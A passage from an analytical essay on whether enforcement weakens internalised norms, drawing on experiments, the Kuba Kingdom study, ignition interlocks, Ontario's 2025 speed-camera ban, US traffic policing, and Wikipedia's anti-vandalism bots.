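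It made little difference whether the experimenters had imposed the rule or the group had voted for it. The spillover grew over time in the groups that voted, but the gradual rise in the required minimum seems to have caused this, rather than the vote. When Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising series of minimums on other groups without a vote, the spillover grew there too.

Two differences in design might explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. The first is how much players had to give to avoid the sanction. In Hong Kong, players escaped the deduction by giving half, so the feedback may have shown them partners who gave just enough to stay out of trouble. The rule that Engl and colleagues imposed from outside required players to contribute everything, and players saw nearly everyone in their group do so. The second difference is that their players always had the second game,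 in which they could cooperate freely and watch others do so. The students in Hong Kong had no such game while the sanctions lasted. These explanations are guesses, since no experiment here varied the two features separately. If the second is right, enforcement does less harm when it leaves some similar conduct alone, which matters for the argument about practice.

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand produced a spillover without a central authority. Participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a single round, each of the two players does better by cheating, but over many rounds they can retaliate, so cooperating may be the better choice. Some participants played under conditions that made cooperation worthwhile, and others under conditions that did not. Everyone then played one-off games, in which no one could retaliate and generosity earned nothing. Those from the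 cooperative environment were more generous, more trusting and readier to punish selfishness. The difference was largest among people who tended to decide by rules of thumb, as one would expect if they had picked up a habit.

Both experiments measured the after-effect immediately, so the habit could be gone within a week. Both also left people free to behave badly. A player who broke the rule set by Engl and colleagues lost money, and a player who cheated in the repeated dilemma lost a partner's goodwill. The results therefore suggest that punishment can leave a good habit behind, but they are weaker evidence about prevention by design, under which people never make the choice that might become a habit.

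### Growing up under a strong state

None of these experiments lasted long enough for enforcement to change how people bring up their children. Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, looked for that kind of change in a case spanning almost four centuries. The Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, formed in the early 17th century. It had police, taxes, trial by jury and several levels of appeal court. The Lele lived across the Kasai river. They came from the same earlier migration as the central Kuba and spoke a related language, but they never had a central state. The rivers largely determined which villages ended up inside the kingdom, so the Lele give some idea of how the Kuba might have turned out without it.

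The researchers tested 499 people in the city of Kananga whose families came from the kingdom or nearby. Each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black sides and three white ones. Before every roll, the participant silently chose which colour meant "me" and which meant another party, such as a stranger or the provincial government. The colour that came up decided who got the note. Nobody could catch a cheat, but honest players would give away half of the 3,000 francs on average.

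Participants generally gave away about 1,000 francs, so cheating was common in every group. After adjustment for age, sex and year, people of Kuba descent gave 88 francs less than everyone else. Among the 105 participants whose ancestors came from the shared migration, the gap between Kuba and Lele was 165 francs. In a second game, in which players could pocket some of the notes, 10 percent of the Kuba (about eight people) stole money at least once, compared with 3.8 percent of the others (about sixteen).

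Lowes and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children act, not how they feel. Teaching a child to dislike cheating takes effort. If courts and police will stop the child from cheating anyway, parents gain less from that effort, so they teach less, and the next generation grows up with weaker scruples. Survey results are consistent with this explanation. Given a list of qualities that children might learn at home, the central Kuba were on average 16 percentage points less likely than the Lele to choose each of the four related to following rules (obedience, responsibility, respect for others and unselfishness). The gap was smaller and not statistically significant for imagination, independence and two similar qualities.

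The researchers also checked several other explanations for the gap. The Kuba were no less generous than other people when they could simply choose how much to give away, no more suspicious of universities or foreigners, and no better at understanding the games. Current income did not explain the gap either.

Still, the main comparison rests on 61 central Kuba and 44 Lele, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to about 305 francs. The effect also did not appear among the peripheral Kuba, who belonged to the kingdom but not to the original migration. Lowes and colleagues find this reassuring because their natural experiment concerns only the central Kuba. It could equally count against their interpretation, since the peripheral Kuba lived under the same courts and police. The sample included fewer than twenty peripheral Kuba, so the result is weak evidence either way.

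Other research comparing whole countries or regions tends to find that good institutions and good conduct go together. Lowes and colleagues suspect that this is partly because rule-abiding peoples build better states. They may be right, but they accept that one kingdom cannot represent all states, and they cannot tell from their data which of the kingdom's institutions, if any, did the damage. In Tabellini's model, enforcement weakens parents' efforts if it mainly affects dealings between people close to each other, and strengthens them if it is aimed at dealings between distant people.

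In exchange, the Kuba got a richer and safer society than the Lele had. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who worked among the Lele, described frequent quarrels and violence in villages where nobody had the authority to give orders. If a society never has to do without the police, it may reasonably accept slightly weaker scruples in return for far less violence.

### A machine that stops drunk drivers

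Most of the enforcement in these studies came from people or human institutions, such as daycare managers, experimenters and Kuba judges. In the game that Engl and colleagues used, every breach automatically brought the same penalty, but the rule lasted only 20 rounds. It is uncertain whether people react to machines in the same way. If crowding out happens because people resent being distrusted, they may resent a machine less than a supervisor. But if it happens because a fixed fine looks like a price, automation could make it worse, since machines can reliably charge the same amount every time.

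An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car. If it measures too much alcohol on the driver's breath, the engine will not start. Courts and licensing authorities usually require the device for a limited period after a drink-driving conviction, so researchers can study what drivers do once it is removed.

Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy reviewed the early trials in *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (2004), a Cochrane systematic review. In the one randomised trial they found, drivers with an interlock had about 64 percent less risk of reoffending while the device was in the car than drivers without one. Neither that trial nor the non-randomised ones showed any benefit after the device was removed. Elder and colleagues added newer studies, for a total of 15, in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving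 and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (2011). Re-arrest rates were a median of 67 percent lower than in comparison groups while interlocks were installed, and rose to about the same level once they were removed.

If police re-arrest 100 drivers in a comparison group, they would re-arrest about 33 in an equally large group with interlocks, and about 100 again once the devices are removed. Every driver in these studies had recently offended, so there is no true "before" figure, and the comparison group serves as the baseline. By that comparison, the result matches town B, dependence without erosion. Months of starting the car sober did not leave a lasting habit, but they also did not make drivers worse than they would otherwise have been, which a reader of Kerr might have feared.

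That second finding is weaker than it looks. Convicted drunk drivers had already broken the rule before they got an interlock, so many probably had little of the internalised norm to lose. To learn whether interlocks erode the norm, researchers would have to install them in the cars of people who never drive drunk and remove them years later. Re-arrests are also an imperfect measure, since police catch only some drunk drivers. Outside the randomised trial, drivers who accept an interlock may also differ from those who prefer to go without a licence.

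Florida can send drivers to alcohol treatment if their interlocks record repeated violations. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 repeat offenders sent to treatment this way. After their interlocks were removed, they reoffended at a rate 32 percent lower than comparable offenders without compulsory treatment. The study was not randomised, so some of the gap may reflect earlier differences between the groups. If the effect is real, it probably came from the treatment, since both groups had interlocks. The interlocks contributed by recording failed breath tests, which showed officials which drivers still needed help.

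## Speed cameras in Ontario and traffic policing in American cities

Speed cameras, unlike interlocks, apply to every driver who passes, so removing them is a better test of whether automated enforcement weakens ordinary drivers' willingness to obey. Every Ontario city with speed cameras had to stop issuing camera tickets on 14 November 2025. Some had measured speeds before the cameras were installed, and several kept measuring after the ban.

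### Toronto's programme

A 2017 Ontario law let municipalities put speed cameras in school zones and community safety zones, which are stretches of road where speeding fines double. Toronto began in January 2020 with 50 mobile cameras, two in each ward, and moved them to new sites every three to six months. It sent more than 25,000 warning letters before issuing its first tickets that July. The city added 25 cameras in 2023 and 75 more in early 2025, for a total of 150.

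The cameras detected speeding automatically, and provincial regulations fixed the penalty. The fine went to the vehicle's owner, regardless of who was driving, and carried no demerit points. According to the City of Toronto, an officer reviewed the images before each notice went out. The officer's job was to check that the evidence met the legal requirements, much as the policeman in Modesto did when he rejected bad photographs.

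Notices came by post, so a driver could collect several fines from one automated speed enforcement (ASE) camera before hearing about the first. In June 2025, the city council asked its staff whether it could cap the number. The ban came before the council had settled the matter, and staff declared the question moot in the City of Toronto's *Update on ASE Infraction Limit Feasibility* (2026). After five years of camera tickets, elected politicians had noticed a harsh side effect and were looking for a way to soften it, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that automation stops people from revising rules.

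The cameras produced 628,165 speeding tickets from January 2025 until the ban, according to the municipal journalist Matt Elliott, whom Marshall cites in *One more sign should do it* (2026). Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the programme a cash grab and dismissed the evidence for it as "a bunch of hogwash." *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban* (Choghri, 2026) reports that Toronto's most notorious camera, on Parkside Drive, had issued more than 70,000 tickets worth $7.5 million, and that vandals cut it down several times. Municipalities, school boards and the province's association of police chiefs all supported the cameras, according to CP24's *Ontario school boards urge Ford to halt plan to scrap speed cameras* (2025). The legislature passed the ban on 30 October, and the cameras were off two weeks later.

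The province of Ontario clearly had the authority to switch off the speed cameras, but the cities that ran them mostly wanted to keep them. A year later, Choghri reports, two-thirds of Torontonians in a poll agreed that there should be more speed cameras.

### Speeds after the ban

Toronto's transportation staff planned three-day speed measurements at 147 former camera sites in autumn 2025 or spring 2026, and had usable results from 104 by June 2026. *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (City of Toronto, 2026) compares these results with speeds while the cameras were running. The 85th-percentile speed, which 85 percent of vehicles do not exceed, had risen by an average of 4.8 km/h. *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it had risen at 101 of the 104 sites.

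The share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0 percent when the cameras were on to 8.1 percent afterwards. The share travelling at least 16 km/h over rose from 0.6 to 2.9 percent, and this increase of about 380 percent is the one in Wilson's headline. Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, later described it as a "four hundred per cent increase in speeds," which is wrong. The share of vehicles going that fast nearly quintupled, but speeds rose by only a few kilometres per hour.

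The results were worst on streets with a 30 km/h limit, where 19.3 percent of vehicles exceeded the limit by at least 11 km/h, up from 4.8 percent when the cameras were operating.

The study has several weaknesses. It had no comparison streets that had never had a camera, so changes in season or traffic could account for part of the increase. Three days is a short time to observe a street. The earlier speeds also came from the enforcement cameras, while the later ones came from other equipment. However, staff ran both kinds of measurement at some sites while the cameras still worked, and the results differed by less than 1 km/h overall, much too little to explain a rise of 4.8 km/h.

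Brampton, a city next to Toronto, kept its measuring equipment the same after the ban by leaving all 185 of its cameras running to collect data without issuing tickets. In the first week after the ban, the number of vehicles traveling more than 11 km/h over the limit rose from 31,581 to 71,258, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed*. Since the cameras were still in place and recording, drivers had evidently been responding to the fines.

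### Why the deaths settle nothing

Toronto's staff also counted fatal collisions from December to May in each of the last five years:

| December to May | Cameras | Fatal collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Yes | 25 | 27 |
| 2022–23 | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| 2023–24 | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 2024–25 | Yes | 17 | 20 |
| 2025–26 | No | 25 | 25 |

People who want the cameras back can cite the rise in fatal collisions from 17 to 25 in a year, but opponents can reply that there were also 25 four years earlier, when cameras were running. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If fatal collisions happened at random at an average rate of 20 per half-year, about one half-year in six would have 25 or more.

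The city-wide total is also a poor measure of the ban's effect, because only two of the 25 collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. The World Health Organization estimates that the risk of a fatal collision rises by 4 to 5 percent for each 1 km/h increase in average speed. If average speeds at the camera sites rose by about as much as the 85th-percentile speeds did, the risk there went up by roughly a quarter. On a base of about two collisions, that would add less than one collision over six months. The ban may also have led people to drive faster elsewhere in the city, as staff suspect, but they have no data on this.

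Serious injuries would be a better measure because they are more common than deaths, but the city takes about six months to complete its records of them. In November 2026, Chow said that 40 people had died on Toronto's roads so far that year and that deaths were up. This may be true, but the same problem of small numbers applies.

### Did drivers end up worse than before?

The withdrawal test also needs figures from before the cameras, and Ottawa has the most useful ones. Global News reports them from a city staff document, which covers six of the eight sites where Ottawa first tried cameras:

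| Percentage of drivers | Before cameras | After four years | One week after the ban | Twelve weeks after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the limit | 16 | 87 | 62 | 41 |
| Far over the limit | 14 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Twelve weeks after the ban, drivers' compliance was still 25 points higher than before the cameras, which rules out erosion. But it had lost 46 of the 71 points it had gained, so the result lies somewhere between habit and dependence.

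But compliance was still falling. It dropped 25 percentage points in the first week and another 21 over the next eleven weeks. At that slower pace it would be back at 16 percent about three months later, though it might well level off first. The twelve-week measurement also came in early February, when snow and ice may have kept some drivers slow. Staff had no comparison streets, so they cannot rule out that driving in Ottawa had changed for other reasons since the "before" measurement, which was more than four years old.

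Erosion is also hard to detect here because 84 percent of drivers at these sites were already breaking the limit before the cameras, so there was little internalised norm to crowd out. The second row is more informative. Most drivers had never gone far over the limit, which suggests that they accepted some informal maximum even if they ignored the official one. If fines had taught them that speeding was merely something to pay for, this kind of speeding might have risen above 14 percent once the fines ended, but twelve weeks later it was at 4.5 percent.

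Toronto's figures are harder to use. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children, working with Toronto Metropolitan University, evaluated the first five rounds of cameras in SickKids' *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023). They had earlier speed data for 204 sites, mostly from rubber tubes that the city had laid across the road. After adjusting for differences such as road type, they found that cameras reduced the proportion of drivers speeding by 45 percent. Comparisons with streets that had no camera suggested that the cameras were responsible. The table below puts their results, in the first two columns of figures, beside totals calculated from the city's 2026 study:

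| Speed limit | Before cameras | With cameras, 2020–22 | With cameras, before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 59.8% speeding | 43.3% | 37.5% | 71.1% |
| 40 km/h | 51.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% |
| 50 km/h (and above, in the 2026 study) | 58.4% | 35.7% | 15.9% | 41.5% |

The table is weak evidence of the cameras' lasting effects because the two studies did not measure the same set of streets, and the 2026 study had only 13 sites with a limit of 30 km/h. Even the two columns for working cameras differ by as much as 20 points, perhaps because compliance kept improving every year, as it did in Ottawa, or perhaps because the later sites were easier. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the cameras eroded restraint on the slowest streets, where 71 percent of drivers now speed compared with 60 percent originally, and left a lasting improvement on the others. Until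 somebody compares the same streets before, during and after the cameras, the 71 percent is only a reason to look for erosion on slow streets.

Toronto had been moving its cameras from site to site for years, which provided small tests of what happens when a camera is withdrawn. The SickKids team measured speeds at 39 sites between 28 and 45 days after a camera had left and found that part of the reduction remained. Linda Rothman, however, discussing later research from the same two institutions, said that speeds "tended to return to previous levels" at sites that lost their cameras. Her comments appear in *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025), published by the injury-prevention charity Parachute. Both findings could be right if the effect fades over a few months. Until the ban, moreover, a driver who saw that a camera had gone could expect to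 find it nearby or see it come back.

Ontario's results look most like those from the ignition interlocks, in that drivers depended on the machine and some of their better behaviour lasted for a while after it was removed. The evidence for crowding out is weak. It would be stronger if Ottawa measured speeds at its six sites again after a year or two and found fewer than 16 percent of drivers keeping to the limit.

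### Replacing the cameras with police

The fines had also paid for 18 traffic police officers, at 3.9 million Canadian dollars a year, and the city's school crossing guards, at $31.2 million. "I don't know how we're going to pay for the 18 traffic cops," Chow said the day before the ban, as quoted in CP24's *Chow asks province to cover cost of crossing guards* (2025). The council voted unanimously to ask the province for the money.

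In March 2026, the council asked the police board what plans the force had to put more officers near schools now that the cameras were gone. The Toronto Police Service Board's *New Business* (2026) for its April meeting includes the request and recommends that the board receive it for information, which required no decision. In June, the City of Toronto's *Updates on Vision Zero Road Safety Initiatives* (2026), which covers the city's plan to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries, reported the police response. The police said they had no spare capacity or budget for more traffic work, but could expand their existing traffic team, for instance through overtime, if the province paid.

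That team wrote about 42,000 tickets in 2025, of which 14,500 were for speeding. The cameras issued 43 times as many speeding tickets in less than a year. The team is presumably the same 18 officers, since its budget matches the $3.9 million the city gives for them. If so, each officer wrote about 2,300 tickets of all kinds. At that rate, the city would need around 270 officers writing only speeding tickets to match the cameras. Police might not need to match them, since a patrol car parked outside a school slows traffic even if the officer writes no tickets, but 18 officers could cover at most 18 of Toronto's 819 schools at once.

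Hartzog and colleagues, who want some enforcement to stay inefficient, might see an advantage in this gap. But it is hard to call the gap proportionate when nobody chose its size.

The province set aside up to $210 million for road safety measures at places that had been eligible for cameras, and Toronto received about $10.6 million of this as interim funding. Chow said in November 2026 that the money promised for crossing guards had still not arrived. Global News reports that Ottawa, where cameras had brought in about $15 million a year, had to cut its 2026 road safety construction budget from $15 million to $7.5 million.

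The cameras do not seem to have deskilled Toronto's police. Officers went on stopping speeding drivers throughout, and the Toronto Police Service (2026) could still announce a campaign of strict enforcement in school zones for the start of term in September. If anything, the cameras added to the city's human enforcement, because their revenue paid for it. But this meant that funding for officers and crossing guards depended on the cameras, so switching them off put that work at risk just when the city needed more of it.

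Toronto might have built a larger traffic squad if it had never had cameras. Comparing police speeding tickets from before 2020 with those from later years would help settle this. For now, Ontario's experience shows that a government can have the authority to return enforcement to people without there being the capacity to carry it out. The province could make the change by passing a law, but the work then fell to cities and police forces that lacked the officers and budget to do it.

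In February 2026, Toronto city staff asked the council to stop creating community safety zones outside school zones until they better understood what the zones achieved without cameras (City of Toronto, 2026).

### Whether cameras displaced American police

One way to check whether cameras cause police to give up traffic work is to look at American cities. In New York, the number of traffic tickets written by police fell by roughly a third, from just over 1 million in 2015 to about 678,000 in 2025. Speed cameras issued more than 4.4 million tickets in 2025, according to the car news site Carscoops, which draws on reporting by SiLive. Cameras therefore issued six or seven times as many tickets as police did, although the police total covers all moving violations and the camera total covers only speeding. In the borough of Staten Island, cameras issued more than 441,000 speeding tickets, over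 100 times as many as the police wrote.

The timing does not fit very well with the idea that the cameras replaced the officers. New York introduced its cameras in 2014 and added more over the following decade, but police tickets fell by almost half in a single year, 2020, and never fully recovered. Tickets for not signalling, not wearing a seat belt and ignoring traffic signs also fell steeply, though speed cameras detect none of these offences. If officers had simply left speeding to the cameras, they would have had more time for the other offences.

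Police also made far fewer stops in places without speed cameras. California did not permit speed cameras until late 2023, but San Francisco police made less than half as many traffic stops that year as in 2018, according to *The Current State of Traffic Enforcement* (2025), a report by the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders. In Los Angeles, stops fell from about 712,000 in 2019 to 331,000 in 2022. Minneapolis had no speed cameras in those years either, and its average monthly stops fell by 82 percent after May 2020.

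The Police Executive Research Forum has better explanations for the decline in traffic enforcement. By 23 March 2020, 62 percent of the law enforcement agencies in one survey had formally told officers to limit the policing they did on their own initiative, to avoid spreading COVID-19. The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd that May took up officers' time, and public criticism made many officers less willing to stop drivers. Resignations and retirements left police forces short of staff, and chiefs moved traffic officers to more urgent work. A captain in Overland Park, Kansas, said his unit had gone from 14 officers to one, then back to three.

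Causation may even run the other way, with cities buying cameras because they have lost traffic officers. Chuck Wexler, who heads the organisation, writes that the shortage of officers made him wonder whether police should rely more on technology, and the organisation's recommendations include traffic cameras. In the statistics, such cities will look much like cities that lost traffic officers because they bought cameras.

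This does not prove that cameras had no effect on police. They may have made it easier for New York to keep traffic policing at its lower level after the pandemic. To test that, researchers would have to compare how far police stops recovered in cities with and without cameras. But traffic policing can collapse without cameras, because an enforcement capacity that depends on officers can disappear within months when staffing or priorities change.

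### When police make fewer stops

*Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions* (Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon, 2026), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, examined crashes in six American cities where police made fewer stops. Average monthly stops fell by 88 percent in Nashville, 82 percent in Minneapolis, 62 percent in Philadelphia, 36 percent in Saint Paul, 23 percent in Chicago and 22 percent in Charlotte. For each city, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the monthly crash counts, used it to project how many crashes there would have been if stops had not fallen, and compared that projection with the actual number.

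Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 15 percent above the projection in Minneapolis and 22 percent above it in Philadelphia. In Nashville, which had the largest fall in stops, such crashes did not increase significantly, and crashes related to speed were 10 percent below the projection. Nashville's data end in February 2020, whereas the fall in stops in Minneapolis and Philadelphia coincided with the pandemic. Perhaps the pandemic made driving more dangerous in those two cities, and the fall in stops mattered less. Severe crashes also rose in Chicago and Saint Paul, where police cut back much less.

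Chaudhary and colleagues wanted to compare these cities with others where stops had stayed level, but they found virtually no large city that qualified and had recent data, which shows how widespread the decline was. They did not study the effects of cameras, and they admit that changes in camera use might have affected their results.

The lack of a clear pattern is less surprising than it sounds, because many traffic stops have little to do with dangerous driving. Police also stop drivers for broken tail lights or tinted windows, sometimes as a pretext to look for drugs or guns. Nashville told its officers to make fewer stops after a 2018 study suggested that the stops were not reducing crime. Making fewer stops for broken tail lights probably does not lead anyone to drive faster. Ontario's cameras, by contrast, had enforced only the speed limit.

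Even when police stop a driver, they may not issue a ticket. According to the Police Executive Research Forum, sheriff's deputies in Monroe County, New York, issued tickets in 78 percent of their stops in 2018 but only 67 percent in 2020 and 2021, when they made far fewer stops. The figures don't show whether the deputies used their discretion wisely.

### Cleveland's return to officers

Cleveland, Ohio, had to go back to human enforcement after its residents voted to ban traffic cameras in 2014. The local public broadcaster Ideastream reported that the police department planned to keep ten officers in the districts where they already worked. Seven more would come from the traffic unit that normally dealt with roadworks and events, and would spend four hours of each shift in school zones or at places with many violations or accidents.

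The police chose those places partly with data from the cameras. A spokesman, Ali Pillow, said the cameras had given the department "a real sense" of where drivers were breaking the rules. Their records had therefore improved the city's ability to enforce traffic laws without them. That benefit would shrink as traffic patterns changed and nobody updated the data. Keeping the cameras measuring without issuing fines, as Brampton decided to do, would prevent that.

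Cleveland could do this because it still had traffic officers to move, but somebody else presumably had to handle their roadworks and events while they were in the school zones. Each round of shifts added 28 hours of traffic enforcement, from seven officers who could cover at most seven places at once. That may be enough to catch the worst drivers at the worst junctions, but it could not give every driver a reason to expect a fine, as a camera does.

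### Safety and fairness

The case for cameras does not depend on whether they make anyone a better person. Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) summarises a study of nearly 1,900 speed cameras that New York installed between 2014 and 2023. In the seven months after the city switched on a camera, collisions within 900 feet (about 270 metres) fell by around 30 percent and injuries by around 16 percent. Speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month. The study covers only one city, whose cameras are all in school zones, and it counts only collisions reported to the police. Still, its estimate of the effect on crashes is far clearer than anything the AAA Foundation researchers could conclude about police stops.

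The researchers, from Rutgers, Chicago and Columbia universities, also argue that cameras are fairer. A camera cannot stop a driver as a pretext for searching the car, and there is no roadside encounter that could turn violent. It also cannot ticket minority drivers more often than white drivers going the same speed in the same spot, as police in Florida apparently did with Lyft drivers.

Even if cameras treat every passing driver alike, their placement can be unfair. If one neighbourhood gets most of the cameras, its residents will pay most of the fines even if they drive like everyone else. Rothman recommends that cities consult residents before installing cameras and then check the results in each neighbourhood. Cameras shift discretion from officers to the planners who choose the sites, as Bovens and Zouridis described. The planners' choices are easier to inspect, because a map of camera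 sites is a public record and an officer's reasons for letting someone go are not.

Traffic policing can also become somewhat safer and fairer without machines. Between 2013 and 2016, police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, concentrated on violations that endanger people, and the average number of safety stops per year rose from 6,119 to 23,786. Compared with similar places, crashes fell by 13 percent, injury crashes by 23 percent and road deaths by 28 percent, according to earlier research that Chaudhary and colleagues review. Los Angeles restricted pretextual stops in 2022, and early data suggested that racial disparities in its traffic stops then narrowed. But Fayetteville got its results by making many more stops in total, which Toronto's police said they had no capacity to do.

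## Wikipedia and Reddit, where volunteers share enforcement with bots

Toronto's police said they could not do more of the cameras' work unless somebody paid for it. Money matters less on Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers write the encyclopedia and enforce its rules. Since 2006 they have shared the removal of vandalism with bots, programs that edit pages with little or no human involvement. Whether Wikipedia could manage without a bot therefore depends on how many volunteers turn up and what they know how to do. In 2011 its most active anti-vandalism bot stopped working four times, and two researchers used these outages to study whether Wikipedia could manage without it.

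### How Wikipedia removes vandalism

Wikipedia generally publishes edits first, and bots and people reject the bad ones afterwards, usually by reverting the article to an earlier version. Bots revert the most obvious vandalism within seconds. Volunteer patrollers handle less obvious cases with software such as Huggle, which queues suspicious edits for them to approve or reject with one click each. Ordinary editors catch some of the rest when they come across a damaged article. A research plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker that Wikipedia's developers use, calls this "slow patrolling" and describes it as happening over days.

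According to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), an administrator called Tawker wrote Wikipedia's first anti-vandalism bot in response to a prank in which people added references to the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia. The bot searched new edits for simple text patterns. ClueBot NG, which editors tested in late 2010, uses machine learning instead. By mid-2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within about five seconds.

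According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, volunteers label past edits as vandalism or constructive, and ClueBot NG calculates how often each word and each two-word phrase occurs in each kind. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about a new edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, unless the editor is on a list of trusted users or has made many edits and received few warnings.

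A person chooses how often the bot may be wrong, and the software works out the threshold from that. In 2024 the limit was 0.1 percent of constructive edits, at which the bot caught about 40 percent of vandalism. An earlier limit of 0.25 percent let it catch about 55 percent. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 edits are vandalism:

| Limit on wrong reverts | Vandalism the bot reverts | Vandalism left for people | Good edits the bot reverts |
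|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 300 | up to 10 |
| 0.25% | 275 | 225 | up to 24 |

At either setting, people still have plenty of vandalism to find, which keeps them in practice. Wikipedia preserves this human work as a side effect of protecting good edits, whereas Hartzog and colleagues wanted agencies to preserve some human work on purpose.

Editors could argue about the limit in public. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records a trial that November in which one editor posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. A developer replied that the rate of 0.25 percent had "generally been deemed an acceptable price" for removing more than half the vandalism. As with Dutch traffic fines, discretion had moved to the people who set up the software, but on Wikipedia they had to defend their choices to the people affected.

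An editor can also overrule the bot. On most pages it will not revert the same person's edits more than once a day, so anyone whose edit it wrongly reverted can make the edit again, which is the advice given on the bot's page. A vandal can do the same, and then a human has to step in.

### The outages of 2011

Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four periods in the first half of 2011 when ClueBot NG was down for days to weeks. During these outages, the time it took for somebody to revert an edit almost doubled. Müller-Birn (2019), in *Bots in Wikipedia*, specifies that this figure is a median. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but somebody eventually reverted the ones missed earlier. Geiger concludes in a summary of the paper that humans took over the bot's work and did it far more slowly.

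This is good evidence that Wikipedia still had the capacity to enforce its rules by hand. The volunteers could recognise vandalism, were allowed to revert it and knew how. Nobody had to hire them, train them or pass a law. Losing ClueBot NG's reverts, which took seconds, would raise the median delay even if everyone else worked as fast as before, so the longer delay doesn't mean that the volunteers had become slower.

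The outages were an easy test, though. The bot had been on trial in November 2010, so volunteers had relied on it for only a few months when the outages began. Earlier bots had caught just 5 to 10 percent of vandalism, so people had until recently done nearly all of this work themselves and had little time to forget how. They also still had Huggle and their other tools, and losing all automation would have been a much harder test.

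Completing the withdrawal test requires knowing how quickly volunteers reverted vandalism before the bot existed. Their speed is weak evidence of their judgment, though, since a patroller can quickly reject the wrong edits.

An outage lasting years could turn out better or worse than these did. Volunteers who work extra hours for two weeks may not do so for two years, and people who had never patrolled without the bot would have to replace some of those who left. But a long outage would also give someone time to write a new bot. Repeating the measurement in the 2020s, after more than a decade of reliance on ClueBot NG, would be a much better test of deskilling.

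### The loss of newcomers

Wikipedia also needs new volunteers, but its number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker and colleagues argue that Wikipedia caused the decline by rejecting too many newcomers, partly with automated tools.

They first checked whether newcomers had simply got worse. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers judged the first edits of newcomers from every half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who at least meant well fell from 92 percent in early 2005 to 80 percent in early 2006, but then stayed roughly level. What happened to these well-meaning people changed much more:

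| Well-meaning newcomers | Started in early 2006 | Started in early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Among well-meaning newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted with a tool rose from zero in 2006 to 40 percent in 2010. Newcomers reverted with a tool were also less likely to get an explanation. By Wikipedia custom, an editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert answers. In 2010, experienced editors who reverted a newcomer by hand replied 56 percent of the time. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary website, averaged 53 percent, and users of Huggle only 7 percent. The major bots never replied, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted them.

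These discussions matter for self-government because newcomers can learn the rules and experienced editors can explain them or admit a mistake. Huggle still requires a human decision, but it makes rejecting an edit so quick that its users mostly skip the discussion. Counting correct decisions would not capture this drawback of partial automation.

It is harder to show that the tools caused newcomers to leave. Well-meaning newcomers who were reverted had odds of staying about 40 percent lower, and if the revert was made with a tool, the remaining odds were almost 90 percent lower. But the second estimate has such a large standard error that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 99 percent. The reverts were also not random, so the edits reverted with tools may have been worse in ways that "well-meaning" does not capture.

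A bigger problem is that most of the fall in retention happened between early 2006 and early 2007, when patrollers were only starting to use tools on these newcomers. ClueBot NG came more than three years later, so it cannot have started the decline.

Even reverts of all kinds explain only part of the fall in retention. The share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted rose by 12 percentage points. About a quarter of those extra people would otherwise have stayed, so if the reverts had driven all of them away, retention would have dropped by 3 points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles, reverts after the first session and a general change of mood could each account for some of the difference. In 2006, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors to care more about quality than quantity, and a libel scandal had led them to tighten the rules on biographies.

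So rejection probably does drive newcomers away, but the case that automation is to blame is weaker. Halfaker and colleagues say that quality would probably suffer without the tools, because removing vandalism would take far more volunteer effort. Causation could also run partly the other way. Müller-Birn raises the possibility that Wikipedia uses more bots because it has fewer editors. Similarly, some American cities may buy cameras because they have lost traffic officers.

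Bots do not make up for missing editors in every job. In *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues examined 4,473 identified quality problems in Wikipedia articles. The number of bots editing an article was unrelated to how long its problem lasted, but problems with more human contributors were resolved sooner. This too is a correlation, and fixing a poor article is a different job from reverting an insult. Still, it suggests that a shortage of people would hurt Wikipedia even if its bots caught all the vandalism.

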